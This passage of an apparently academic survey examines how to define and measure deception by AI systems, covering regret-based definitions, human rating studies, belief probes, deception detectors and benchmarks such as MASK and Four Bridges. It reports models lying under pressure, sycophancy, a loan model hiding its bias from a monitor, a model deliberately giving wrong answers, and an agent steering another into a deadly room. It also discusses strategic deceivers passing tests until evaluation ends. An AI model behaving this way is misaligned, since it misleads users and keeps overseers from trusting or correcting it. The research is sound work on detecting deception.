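The regret-based definition gives mixed results for honest mistakes. Suppose a tennis ball is equally likely to be in or out, and the player gains 1 by acting on the truth. Without the umpire, the player is right half the time. With an umpire who is 99% accurate, regret is 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49, so the umpire is altruistic overall. This is a clear improvement on the 2022 definition, under which a 1% error rate is enough to create an incentive to deceive. But the regret paper also describes a speaker as deceptive if it takes an action that reduces the listener's expected reward. On that wording, the umpire deceives the player each time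 he makes a wrong call, even if the mistake is honest.

With a white lie, the two kinds of regret can have opposite signs. Suppose a patient thinks regular exercise could be worth 0, 3 or 10 to them, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that it requires effort worth 2. The expected value is only 1.9, so they don't exercise. The true value is 3. A nutritionist says it is 10, and the patient believes this and starts exercising, for a real gain of 1. Task regret is −1, so the lie is altruistic. Belief regret is 0.3, because the patient no longer gives any probability to the truth. If the two are combined in a weighted sum, the nutritionist is deceptive only if belief counts for more than 3.3 times as much as task reward. Telling the patient the truth would also have given a task regret of −1, so task regret cannot distinguish this lie from an honest answer.

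| Test case | Task regret | Belief regret | 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| War game, S weak and defends | Zero | Zero, or positive if T is naive | Deception |
| SmartVault | Zero | Zero | No deception |
| Withheld report that predicts an attack | Zero | Zero | Deception |
| Umpire, over all calls | Negative | Negative | No deception |
| Umpire, one wrong call | Positive | Positive | No deception |
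| Nutritionist's white lie | Negative | Positive | Deception |

All the regret verdicts are derived. The last entry in the right-hand column is also derived, on the assumption that the nutritionist would have told the truth to a patient who was going to exercise anyway.

### The first rating study

Abdulhai and colleagues used three scenarios: the house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between two colleagues. Their model chose what the speaker would reveal or misstate, and a language model put it into natural sentences. Each of the 50 participants saw ten random interactions from each scenario, 1,500 in all, and rated how deceptive the speaker was from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated how closely each kind of regret correlated with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. They also had three language models rate the same interactions. GPT-4 came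 closest to the human ratings in all three scenarios.

| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret matches people's ratings of deception better than task regret does in every comparison. The ratings apparently depend more on whether the listener ends up misinformed than on whether they end up worse off, which counts against defining deception by task reward alone.

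The case for the combined measure is weaker. The researchers used regression to choose the weights that best predicted the ratings, so the combined measure was bound to fit those ratings at least as well as either measure alone. A fairer test would use ratings kept out of the regression, but they report no such test. The gain is also small in the house sale, where the share of the variation in ratings that the measure accounts for (the squared correlation) rises only from 45% to 49%. In the nutrition scenario, the combined measure accounts for only 14%.

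The correlations also give no evidence that zero regret is the right boundary between deceptive and neutral, which is the most contested part of the definition. Adding 5 to every regret score would not change any of them, because they depend only on how scores and ratings move together. The disputed verdicts on the war game, SmartVault and the withheld report all depend on where the boundary lies.

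### A second study with more measures

Some of the same researchers studied longer conversations in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Language models played both sides in four tasks: a house sale, nutrition advice, an appeal for charity and a negotiation over books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues, 15 per task, again from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the ratings with five automatic measures. A language model acted as judge for three of them, and for the other two a language model estimated what the listener believed at each point.

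| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the facts the listener's beliefs are at the end than at the start, per utterance | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction, per utterance | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of utterances the judge thinks the speaker meant to deceive with | 0.672 |
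| Falsehood count | Share of utterances the judge thinks are deliberately false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of intended deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

The "deceptive regret" in this table differs from the regret in the 2024 paper. It is unsigned, so a listener who learns the truth scores as high as one who is misled to the same extent. Belief misalignment is closer to the earlier belief regret.

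Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate the difference between belief misalignment and deceptive regret with the example of an honest house seller. The buyer starts out wrong about two of the house's five features and ends up right about all five. Belief misalignment is −0.67, which correctly marks the seller as honest. Deceptive regret is 2, and its usual range for this task is 0 to 2.5.

Deceptive regret came second, at 0.738, despite this obvious flaw. Honest persuasion may have been rare in the sample, so that beliefs mostly changed when someone was misleading the listener. A badly wrong definition can therefore still correlate highly with people's ratings on a given set of dialogues. The gap between first and second place is also small for a sample of 60 dialogues. If we treat the dialogues as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and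 from about 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret.

The paper's examples also raise doubts about the winning measure, belief misalignment. In one, a charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya but never mentions that the charity lacks a passionate team and has not yet helped 100 children. No utterance is false, so the deception count is zero, while belief misalignment is 0.25. The paper presents this as deception by omission that only belief misalignment detects. But its belief estimates show that the donor already held both false beliefs before the worker spoke. The measure subtracts the donor's initial errors from the final ones, so false beliefs that merely persist add nothing to it.

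The 0.25 comes from two other features. According to the estimates, by the end the donor now falsely believes that the charity has high administrative costs, and no longer believes in the Kenyan kitchen, which the worker described throughout the conversation. It is hard to see how the worker's omissions could have caused either change, so the language model that estimated the donor's beliefs probably made a mistake.

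The nutrition example, where belief misalignment is 0.33, has a similar problem. Half of this score arises because the patient supposedly stops believing that exercise boosts energy after the nutritionist correctly says that it does. The patient had said they did not *want* to exercise. After the nutritionist's first reply, which concerns only protein, the estimated beliefs match the patient's stated preferences exactly, so the model may well have recorded what the patient wanted as what the patient believed. Two examples are too few to show how common such errors are, but anyone who adopts the measure should check the belief estimates by hand or ask human listeners what they believe.

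### Whether raters care about intent

Comparing the last three measures in the table with those based on the listener's beliefs looks like a test of intent against effect. The judge is told to assess whether a response "intend[s] to deceive" for the count and the rating, and whether information is "deliberately false" for the falsehood count. All three measures did worse than the belief-based ones, but this doesn't necessarily show that people care more about effect than intent.

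That conclusion would be premature, because the judge may be bad at recognising intent. Its instructions for the count and the rating open with the same question, but the count requires a yes or no and the rating a number from 1 to 5. The correlation is 0.672 for the count and 0.584 for the rating. If changing the form of the answer changes the result that much, wording could also explain part of the difference between intent and effect.

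A more basic limitation is that the speakers in both studies know the facts. A speaker who misleads someone while knowing the truth usually does so on purpose, or at least knowingly, so intent and effect go together in the data. The definitions disagree most sharply about speakers who are honestly mistaken, like the umpire. The dialogues include no such speakers, so we can't tell from either study whether ordinary people would consider his wrong call deceptive.

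A direct test would keep the effect the same and vary one condition at a time. One group could read about an umpire who wrongly calls a ball in because he misjudged it, and another about an umpire who makes the same call because he took a bribe. A third group could read about an umpire who calls the ball in while believing it was out, when it was actually in. Comparing the first two cases would show whether people require intent, and the third would show whether they require falsity. Asking separately whether the umpire lied and whether he deceived the player would also matter, because someone can deceive with a true statement and people may apply different standards to the two words.

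Surveys about real AI systems do not fill this gap. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about deceptive answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Oversimplified answers were the most common kind, encountered by 54%, followed by outdated ones, encountered by 42%. The researchers set intent aside and drew up the categories in advance, partly from earlier work on fake news. The percentages therefore show how many participants had encountered such answers, not whether they considered them deceptive. Participants held developers and hosting platforms responsible, and users to a lesser extent, but people can hold a company responsible for a misleading answer without thinking that the software deceived anyone.

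Moral approval may also distort ratings. Nautilus' *When Liars Are Perceived as More Moral* (2026) describes research, with nearly 900 participants in its first part, which found that attitudes towards white lies are more complicated than a general disapproval of lying. If raters give a kind lie a 2 because they approve of it, they are rating how bad it is rather than how deceptive. Moral judgement could also explain why task regret adds something to belief regret in the first study. People may just mark harmful speakers more severely, or they may think that harm makes a statement more deceptive.

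Task reward might also help to predict deception without being part of the concept. *Should I Trust You?* presents a method for detecting human deception in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, partly by calculating how much the players stand to gain from a proposed deal. An offer that looks too good to be true is a warning sign, even though making generous offers is not what deception means.

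### When raters disagree

Neither rating study reports how closely its raters agreed, though Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that deception is "inherently subjective" and that differing interpretations may have added noise. Without that figure, the correlations are hard to interpret. If only a quarter of the variation in individual ratings reflected the interaction and the rest came from differences between raters, even a perfect measure would correlate with the ratings at only 0.5, the square root of 0.25. The combined measure's 0.48 for small talk would then be close to the best possible. If the share were 81%, the maximum correlation would be 0.9, and 0.48 would be mediocre.

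Average ratings can hide disagreement. If half the raters gave the honest umpire a 1 and the other half gave him a 5, the average would be 3, a rating no one chose. Such a split would suggest that people use "deceive" in two senses, one that requires intent and one that does not. Defining each sense separately, as Carnap did with confirmation, would then make more sense than fitting a single formula to the average. Researchers should therefore publish the full distribution of ratings for each case.

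Another response is to replace impressions with written rules. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, annotators check the agent's statements to the user against the record of what it did, looking for statements that materially mislead. The annotators make no claim about intent, but they exclude honest uncertainty and reliance on a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to doubt. Silence counts as concealment only if the agent knew the withheld fact and the fact was material. These rules would clear the umpire because they take into account what the speaker knew or could have known.

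In the game used in *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly. The paper classifies that agent by a fixed rule, based on how clearly it warned the others and whether it steered anyone towards the room. Under this rule, suggesting that a particular agent take the deadly room counts as a deceptive act even if the speaker has openly said that the room is deadly. Many people would probably call that callous or strange, but not deceptive, since the other agent knows the truth. Rules like this should make coders agree more often, but such agreement is no evidence that the rule matches the intended concept.

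### Whether ordinary usage should decide

Some people would say that none of this matters much, because a technical concept does not have to follow everyday usage. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, does not try to preserve the everyday ideas of intent and belief. It first proposes calling a signal deceptive if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate and benefits the sender. It includes the second condition because its subject is communication that misleads systematically rather than by chance. A poll showing that most people use the word differently would not refute such an account, just as a poll showing that most people called whales fish would not have refuted the zoologists' concept of fish.

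The objection holds for definitions that researchers use only among themselves, such as one used to penalise misleading messages during training. If the penalty makes a system's users better informed, it works, whatever people would call the behaviour it discourages. But the objection fails once a company assures the public that its assistant does not deceive people, because customers' ratings are then direct evidence about whether that claim is misleading. Ratings are also a useful check on experts, who may have grown used to the odd results their own definitions give.

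In Carnap's terms, ratings measure a definition's similarity to the old concept but not its fruitfulness. They are most informative for cases where the candidate definitions disagree. A few hundred answers about the umpire, the white lie and the weak S that bluffs are more useful for choosing between the 2023 definition and regret than sixty dialogues between a listener and a well-informed speaker.

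## Applying definitions of deception to language models

The description of the war game includes the payoffs, so anyone can calculate what the signaller intends. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, has no stated payoffs. Even researchers who think it has beliefs and intentions don't agree on how to identify them.

Definitions written for language models treat the deceiver's mental states in two ways. Some leave them out and define deception by its effect on the person addressed. Others replace belief and intention with states that a machine could more plausibly have. Thormann defends the second approach in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. The paper is a draft, and a 2026 conference abstract with the same title and definition appears under the name Berger.

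### Definitions based on effects

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive about some question if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, the hearer has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think, but does not have to reason well.

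Suppose a user gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and would settle on 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. A chatbot's answer is deceptive if it lowers the user's probability to 0.2, but not if it raises it to 0.5. An answer that raises it to 0.95 is also deceptive, even if the claim is true, because 0.95 is further from 0.6 than 0.3 was.

Tarsney chose the hearer's own considered view as the standard, rather than the truth, to rule out paternalism. If only the accuracy of the final belief mattered, an AI could, without counting as deceptive, hide real side effects of vaccines to keep people believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. But Tarsney's standard can count a truthful statement as deceptive when the speaker has private information. Suppose a company's public records look healthy, and its internal assistant truthfully warns an employee that it is about to go bankrupt. The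 warning moves the employee away from what the public evidence supports, so it is deceptive on Tarsney's wording.

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) begins with a minimal condition. As Thormann reports it, a system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, or stop someone from acquiring true ones, and does so because this serves its goals. A system has a goal, in this sense, if attributing one to it helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The paper then describes how systems that meet the condition differ, for example in how skilfully they deceive and how much they know about their situation.

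Two surveys share the title *AI Deception*. In *AI Deception* from 2023, Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to promote some outcome other than the truth. In *AI Deception* from 2025, Chen and colleagues adapt a definition from research on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief, acts on it, and

- the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain,
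- the action is a rational response to the belief, and
- the belief differs from what the signaller believes.

Although this formal definition doesn't require intent, it still isn't behavioural in the sense used so far, because its last condition refers to the signaller's belief. The summary by Chen and colleagues gives a different version, in which the receiver's belief must be *false*. A model that sincerely passes on a mistake and benefits from it deceives only under the summary's version, while a misinformed would-be liar who accidentally tells the truth deceives only under the formal one.

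### Definitions based on internal states

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines strategic deception as attempting to systematically cause false beliefs to achieve something. A failed attempt counts. Deception is more strategic when it is more consistent and better planned. A pathological liar who tells many people unconnected lies is not strategically deceptive.

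Apollo Research adapted this definition from the one by Ward and colleagues, dropping the clause that the deceiver does not believe the claim. It thought that "systematically causing a false belief" already implies this, and also doubted that the clause was necessary, since someone who thinks a claim is only probably false may still deceive.

Thormann builds a definition from "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", generalised versions of beliefs and desires. A system has them if it has two kinds of internal state that meet two requirements. First, a g-belief that p and a g-desire for q must together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q when p is true. Second, it must be possible to change the behaviour by changing either state while keeping the other. "Function" means that the states exist because they had this effect in design, training or selection. They can therefore malfunction,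 and g-beliefs can be false.

A thermostat qualifies because changing either the measured temperature or the target can change whether the heating comes on. An animal's alarm call that always triggers flight does not qualify, because the information and the response cannot vary independently.

Under Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if

- its behaviour causes them to believe something false, or stops them from coming to believe the truth,
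- the system g-believes that the claim is false,
- it g-desires that they believe the claim, or that they do not believe the truth,
- it g-believes that its behaviour will bring this about, and
- these states cause the behaviour in the way they function to do.

Thormann's definition avoids a problem with the 2023 definition by Ward and colleagues, under which a signaller that always defends has no belief about its own strength. Thormann requires only that *some* sufficiently different belief would change what the signaller does. A weak signaller that would retreat if it thought the target had already decided not to attack can therefore g-believe that it is weak. A signaller that mistakes itself for strong can likewise g-believe that it is strong, so its honest mistake doesn't count as deception. But applying this definition requires looking inside the signaller, because a network trained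 to defend every time might ignore its own strength altogether, in which case its bluff would not be strategic deception.

### Five cases

Thormann tests the definitions on several examples. In one, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. Her friend John laughs at her for getting the day wrong. She hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday.

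In another example, a language model has learned from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks about it, the model says that it exists and links to a forum post, which convinces the user. Thormann stipulates that the model internally represents the claim as true, in the same way as it represents Paris as the capital of France.

The other three cases are:

- Sycophancy. A model agrees with users because it received worse ratings in training when it contradicted them.
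- Hallucination. A model makes up a fact, such as a reference that does not exist, without this being a means to anything.
- The opossum. It plays dead whenever it feels threatened, and the predator takes it for dead.

| Case | Tarsney | Dung | Chen and colleagues, formal version | Apollo Research | Thormann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's phone | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seahorse emoji | Yes | Yes, if convincing users serves a goal | No | No | No |
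| Sycophancy as a habit | Yes, if it misleads | Yes, if the user's false belief serves a goal | Only if the model believes otherwise | No | No |
| Hallucination | Yes, if it convinces | Only if it occurs because it wins users' trust | No, unless it recurs because it pays | No | No |
| Opossum | Not covered | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

Thormann gives the verdicts for Dung's, Tarsney's and Thormann's own definitions, except for the opossum under Tarsney's definition, which excludes it by covering only statements to people. Chen and colleagues give the verdict on hallucination under their definition, and Apollo Research gives the verdict on sycophancy under its own. The remaining verdicts follow from the definitions, assuming the emoji model's internal representation counts as a belief. The formal version of Chen and colleagues' definition gives no clear answer for the opossum, because it depends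 on whether an opossum has a belief about being alive.

Park and colleagues' account is hard to place in this table. They list sycophancy, imitating common mistakes and giving unfaithful explanations as deception, but warn that these are less clear cases than strategic deception. Chen and colleagues also list sycophancy as deception, although it meets their formal conditions only when the model's own belief differs from the user's.

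### Two tests of adequacy

Thormann judges the definitions by two conditions from the philosophers Artiga and Paternotte. One of them, the error condition, requires a definition to distinguish deception from mere error. A weak reading requires only that at least one error not count as deception. Thormann prefers a stronger reading, which requires that most typical errors not count. Tarsney's definition fails the stronger reading because it counts any convincing mistake about publicly known facts as deceptive.

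Dung's definition could perhaps avoid counting Mary as a deceiver. She benefits because John believes her, and she would have shown him the phone on a real Tuesday too, so the *falsity* of his belief does nothing for her. But by the same reasoning, ordinary liars wouldn't count as deceivers either. A dishonest car seller wants the buyer to believe that the engine is sound, and would be just as happy if it were. The seller differs from Mary in knowing that the claim is false. According to Thormann, Dung accepts that a system's own beliefs, if it has any, matter more to whether it deceives than whether the false belief serves its goals.

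Thormann acknowledges that neither Tarsney nor Dung was trying to define strategic deception. Tarsney defined deceptive statements, and Dung defined a minimal capability. These cases show that their definitions cannot simply be extended to strategic deception, but not that they fail at their original purposes. Someone who wants to stop a chatbot from misinforming people, for example, will want a definition that covers the seahorse answer.

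Under the extensional condition, other things being equal, the better definition is the one that more closely matches what researchers usually call deception. Thormann points out that researchers often describe strategic deception in terms of intent or reasoning, and that many exclude reflexes and incidental errors. This usage supports Thormann's definition for strategic deception, though it is unsurprising because several of those researchers include intent in their own definitions.

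People use the word "deception" in too many ways for usage to settle much about how to define deception in general. For example, the taxonomy in *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* covers both misleading outputs that are by-products of training and those a model selects as a means to an end.

### Whether danger depends on what is inside

Tarsney ignores internal states mainly for a practical reason. If a system can persuade voters to support an authoritarian, or persuade its operators to connect it to other systems, Tarsney thinks "it poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head".

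Thormann agrees, but argues that strategic deception is a better sign of this ability. A system that tracks its listener's beliefs and evidence can adapt its approach to them, which a system that misleads only by habit probably can't do. Tarsney similarly allows, in a footnote, that a system that intends to deceive may succeed in a wider range of circumstances.

The remaining question, which measure better predicts harm, is empirical. Thormann argues that the narrower definition gives fewer false alarms, which seems plausible, but it could also miss more harmful cases. In one of Tarsney's examples, a political campaign uses a language model to write personalised messages, and nobody on the staff knows that some of them are false. Such messages could mislead a great many people even if neither the staff nor the model had the goal of causing false beliefs.

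In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda defend a narrow focus on strategic deception for a different reason. Developers can measure sycophancy in a model's behaviour and train against it, but a strategic deceiver might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Behavioural tests are therefore least trustworthy for strategic deception, so that is where developers most need to examine the model's internals.

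Tarsney's definition also takes a lot of human work to apply directly. An evaluator would have to compare what people believe before a statement, what they believe after it, and what they would endorse after seeing all the evidence. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model, and suggests training other AI systems to do most of the work.

### What would count as a model's belief

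Researchers need a way to identify a language model's beliefs before they can apply a definition of deception that refers to the deceiver's beliefs. A common approach is to feed the model true and false statements and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally before producing an output. Researchers then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a statement is true.

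A probe that does this well has found a candidate for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for such candidates, which Thormann summarises:

- Accuracy. The representations are mostly right in areas where the model answers competently.
- Coherence. They do not contradict one another.
- Uniformity. Similar patterns represent truth across many subjects, so that a probe trained on geography would also work on chemistry.
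- Use. The model relies on them to produce its answers.

A g-belief has to fully meet only the criterion of use. It does not have to be uniform, and it can be less accurate and coherent than a belief. Thormann gives the example of a model that has learned to g-believe that every user's idea is brilliant, because this helps it please users. Such a model would not be strategically deceiving anyone when it praised a bad idea, since it would g-believe its own praise. A system could therefore escape Thormann's definition by manipulating its own beliefs, as Ward and colleagues feared for standards based on honesty.

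The evidence that language models have such states is incomplete. Probes often find patterns that seem to track whether statements are true, but these patterns may instead track something that correlates with truth in the training data, such as what is socially acceptable to say. In other experiments, researchers edited a model's internal record of where Seattle's Space Needle is, and the model then placed it in Paris. This suggests that some internal states drive answers, but researchers found those states by a different method, so the states that probes find may not drive answers.

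The closest evidence Thormann cites comes from Yang and colleagues, who told models either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. When models capable of lying were told to lie, their activation patterns for true and false statements swapped in the last layers. Replacing those activations with ones from honest runs made the answers honest again. Zhu and colleagues found that a probe could identify what a character in a story believed and whether that belief was true.

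We lack evidence that a model represents how *its own answer* will change the user's beliefs, and that this representation influences the answer. Thormann suggests looking for the representation at the end of a deceptive answer and then disrupting it. If the model became worse at deceiving, that would be evidence of g-beliefs about the listener. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* is less hopeful, describing the link between intentions and a network's internal workings as a problem that would remain open even after much progress in reading those workings. A single variable might correspond to an intention, but that is only one possibility.

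### Why genuine examples are hard to label

A deception detector is a method for telling when a model is deceiving, sometimes from its activations alone. Testing a detector requires examples known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have suitable examples of strategic deception.

It can be hard to tell strategy from reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation looks more likely. It is similarly unclear whether a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is trying to mislead her or has only learned to respond to the name.

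A harder case is a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. That could be a plan to conceal its bias, or just a habit of phrasing. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models that act embarrassed when caught overselling their work, and then do it again. A person would more likely have tried to cover it up, so the overselling looks more like habit than strategy.

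Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but its answer also described the agent's rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as a novel would. An actor who says false things on stage deceives nobody, and it is unclear whether the model was deceiving or only acting.

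In an early version of another test, a user asks a multiple-choice biology question, says that the right answer will help build a weapon, and requests a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A check that compares the letter with the right answer would label this as deception, even though the model disclosed what it was doing.

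A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it called itself Qwen when asked. Gemini may have been sincere, even though its answer looks like a lie, because they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. When it was playing a character like the secret service agent, it almost always identified itself as Gemini once they told it to stop role-playing.

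Researchers could instead label deception using the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it is going to mislead the user, there is little doubt that it intends to deceive. But if a model deceives without writing that down, this method would label its answer honest. A detector that did well on these labels might only have learned to recognise written plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues regard such labels as useful for current models but not as a complete solution.

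### Separating lying from being wrong

Some benchmarks measure something narrower than deception. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. They first find out what the model believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model that normally says the capital of Australia is Canberra but switches to Sydney under pressure is lying, while a model that says Sydney because it believes it is wrong but honest.

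The difference between honesty and accuracy matters because, according to Ren and colleagues, many tests presented as measures of honesty mostly measure accuracy. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A test that mixed the two could have made honesty appear to improve with size.

MASK meets the error condition by design, because it never counts a sincere mistake as a lie, but it still relies on assumptions about belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the benchmark's six categories skips the questions about belief because the prompt supplies the facts. The secret service scenario belongs to this category, and the model may not believe those facts if it treats the prompt as fiction. In the other categories, MASK assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes, but Gemini's belief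 about its identity may have changed.

MASK also measures statements, so a model could do well on it while misleading people through omissions or carefully chosen truths. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI uses the benchmark in its risk management framework. A good score would be evidence against lying under pressure, but not against deception in Tarsney's or Dung's sense.

Other researchers have tried to study deception without pressuring the model or without asking about its beliefs. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) examines ordinary prompts that do not push the model to lie. It defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, and measures intention and behaviour separately.

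*Lying to Win* (2026) uses a guessing game in which the model has picked an object. The researchers copy the conversation into parallel branches and ask about a different remaining candidate in each. If the model says no in every branch, it has contradicted itself, which they count as deception. In the "Loss-Definition" condition, the rate was 0% for GPT-4o, 0.32% for Qwen-3-235B and 1.28% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

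This method is exact and requires no judge, but it detects contradictions, which are not quite the same as lies. A model might deny every candidate because it never settled on one. It could also lie by saying yes to the wrong object, which this method would not detect.

### How the definition changes the measured rate

*Four Bridges* (2026) shows how much the measured rate of deception can depend on the definition. It studies a game in which only one of four agents knows which room is deadly. The researchers ran 392 games, 49 with each of eight models as the informed agent, and classified 73% of them as deceptive under a broad definition that includes omission. They also published the number of games in each category, so readers can recalculate the rate under narrower definitions.

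Of the 285 deceptive games, 122 were classed as "Withheld", meaning the informed agent stayed silent or went along with someone else's plan to send an agent into the deadly room. Without these, 163 games remain, or 42%. In nearly all of those, the informed agent itself suggested the deadly room to someone. Only 4 games, or 1%, were in the categories for false statements and false offers, although some of the others may have included a false statement.

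| Informed model | Broad definition | Without "Withheld" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% |

The definition changes the models' ranking as well as their measured rates of deception. Grok 4.6 ties for most deceptive under the broad definition, but ranks sixth of eight under the narrower one, which excludes "Withheld". GPT-5.6 Luna looks far more deceptive than GPT-5.6 Terra under the broad definition, but equally deceptive under the narrower one.

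The narrower count depends on whether the informed agent suggested the deadly room or merely went along with another agent's plan to send someone there, a distinction that people found hard to apply. Three annotators classified 24 of the games by the same rules, and much of their disagreement with the automatic classification was about which agent the plan had come from.

The definition can even determine whether deception appears to rise or fall. In a second version of the game, the researchers told every agent that one of them knew which room was deadly. The number of honest games rose from about 80 to 229, so the deception rate under the broad definition fell from 73% to at most about 42%. But under a definition that counts only false statements, the number of deceptive games rose from 1 to 42, mostly because informed agents denied knowing anything when asked.

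These categories still do not establish strategic deception in Thormann's sense. In one game, Claude Opus 5 proposed a plan that sent another agent into the deadly room. It had written in a field for private thoughts that whoever went there would die, "but that's not my problem". The model knew the danger and benefited from the other agent's ignorance, but the note does not show that it *wanted* the other agent to stay ignorant. The researchers left these private notes out of their classification, partly because a model may not write down everything relevant.

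*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software development, gives seven models 720 tasks each. It reports separate rates for "passive" deception, in which the user explicitly asks for something deceptive, and "active" deception. For the active tasks, it also reports hallucinations and failures of ability separately. Because these results are separate, someone who rejects the benchmark's definition of deception can leave out a category.

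## Testing whether a system counts as an agent

Ward and colleagues define deception using a causal graph in which someone has already labelled one variable as the signaller's decision and another as its utility. For a real system, such as a trained neural network, people may disagree about those labels. The adaptation test is a way to settle such disagreements by experiment. It consists of checking whether the system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

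### The adaptation test, step by step

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on whatever points into it. They call the result a mechanised causal graph. The mouse on ice has three ordinary variables, so it has three mechanisms:

- M(D), the mechanism of its choice, is the mouse's policy.
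- M(X), the mechanism of its position, is the probability that it lands on the side it chose, which is 0.75.
- M(U), the mechanism of its payoff, is the probability that the cheese is on the right, which is 0.9.

An experimenter then looks for arrows between mechanisms. To find out whether M(U) influences M(D), they hold the other mechanisms fixed, change M(U) and see whether M(D) changes too. For example, they could move the cheese for many runs, so that the mouse can learn of the change, and record what it does once it has stopped learning.

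When the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the expected utilities of going right (0.70) and going left (0.30) swap. The mouse switches to going left, so the experimenter draws an arrow from M(U) to M(D). The expected utilities also swap if the cheese probability stays at 0.9 but the mouse's probability of landing on its chosen side falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the experimenter draws an arrow from M(X) to M(D) as well.

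The test can miss an agent if the change is too small. If p is the probability of landing on the chosen side and q the probability that the cheese is on the right, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts this advantage from 0.40 to 0.10, but right is still the better choice. An experimenter who tried only that change would find no arrow and conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

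So far the mouse responds to the ice and to the cheese alike, and nothing distinguishes what it wants from what it uses to get it. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting links in the ordinary graph. An arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V, is *terminal* if

- V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, and
- V's mechanism stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

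If the mouse is equally likely to eat wherever it lands, it has no reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from M(X) fails the first condition. The arrow from M(U) meets that condition automatically because the payoff affects nothing else in the graph. If the mouse instead lands on a random side whatever it chooses, it has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese, so the arrow from M(U) also meets the second condition and is terminal.

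A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. Terminal arrows also show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. Here D is a decision, U is its utility, and X is a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right labels under certain assumptions, such as that agents always choose an optimal policy.

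One of Kenton and colleagues' assumptions is that an agent always breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way. This is a demanding assumption, because real animals and people often don't. Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese out of habit, even when the floor sends it to a random side. Its policy still responds to the cheese when its choice makes no difference, so the arrow fails the second condition and the mouse doesn't count as an agent. The assumption excludes this case.

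### Comparing goals with mechanical rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a record of what a system did and compare two explanations of it. A device reacts to its inputs according to a rule. An agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with some rate of error. If both explanations start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

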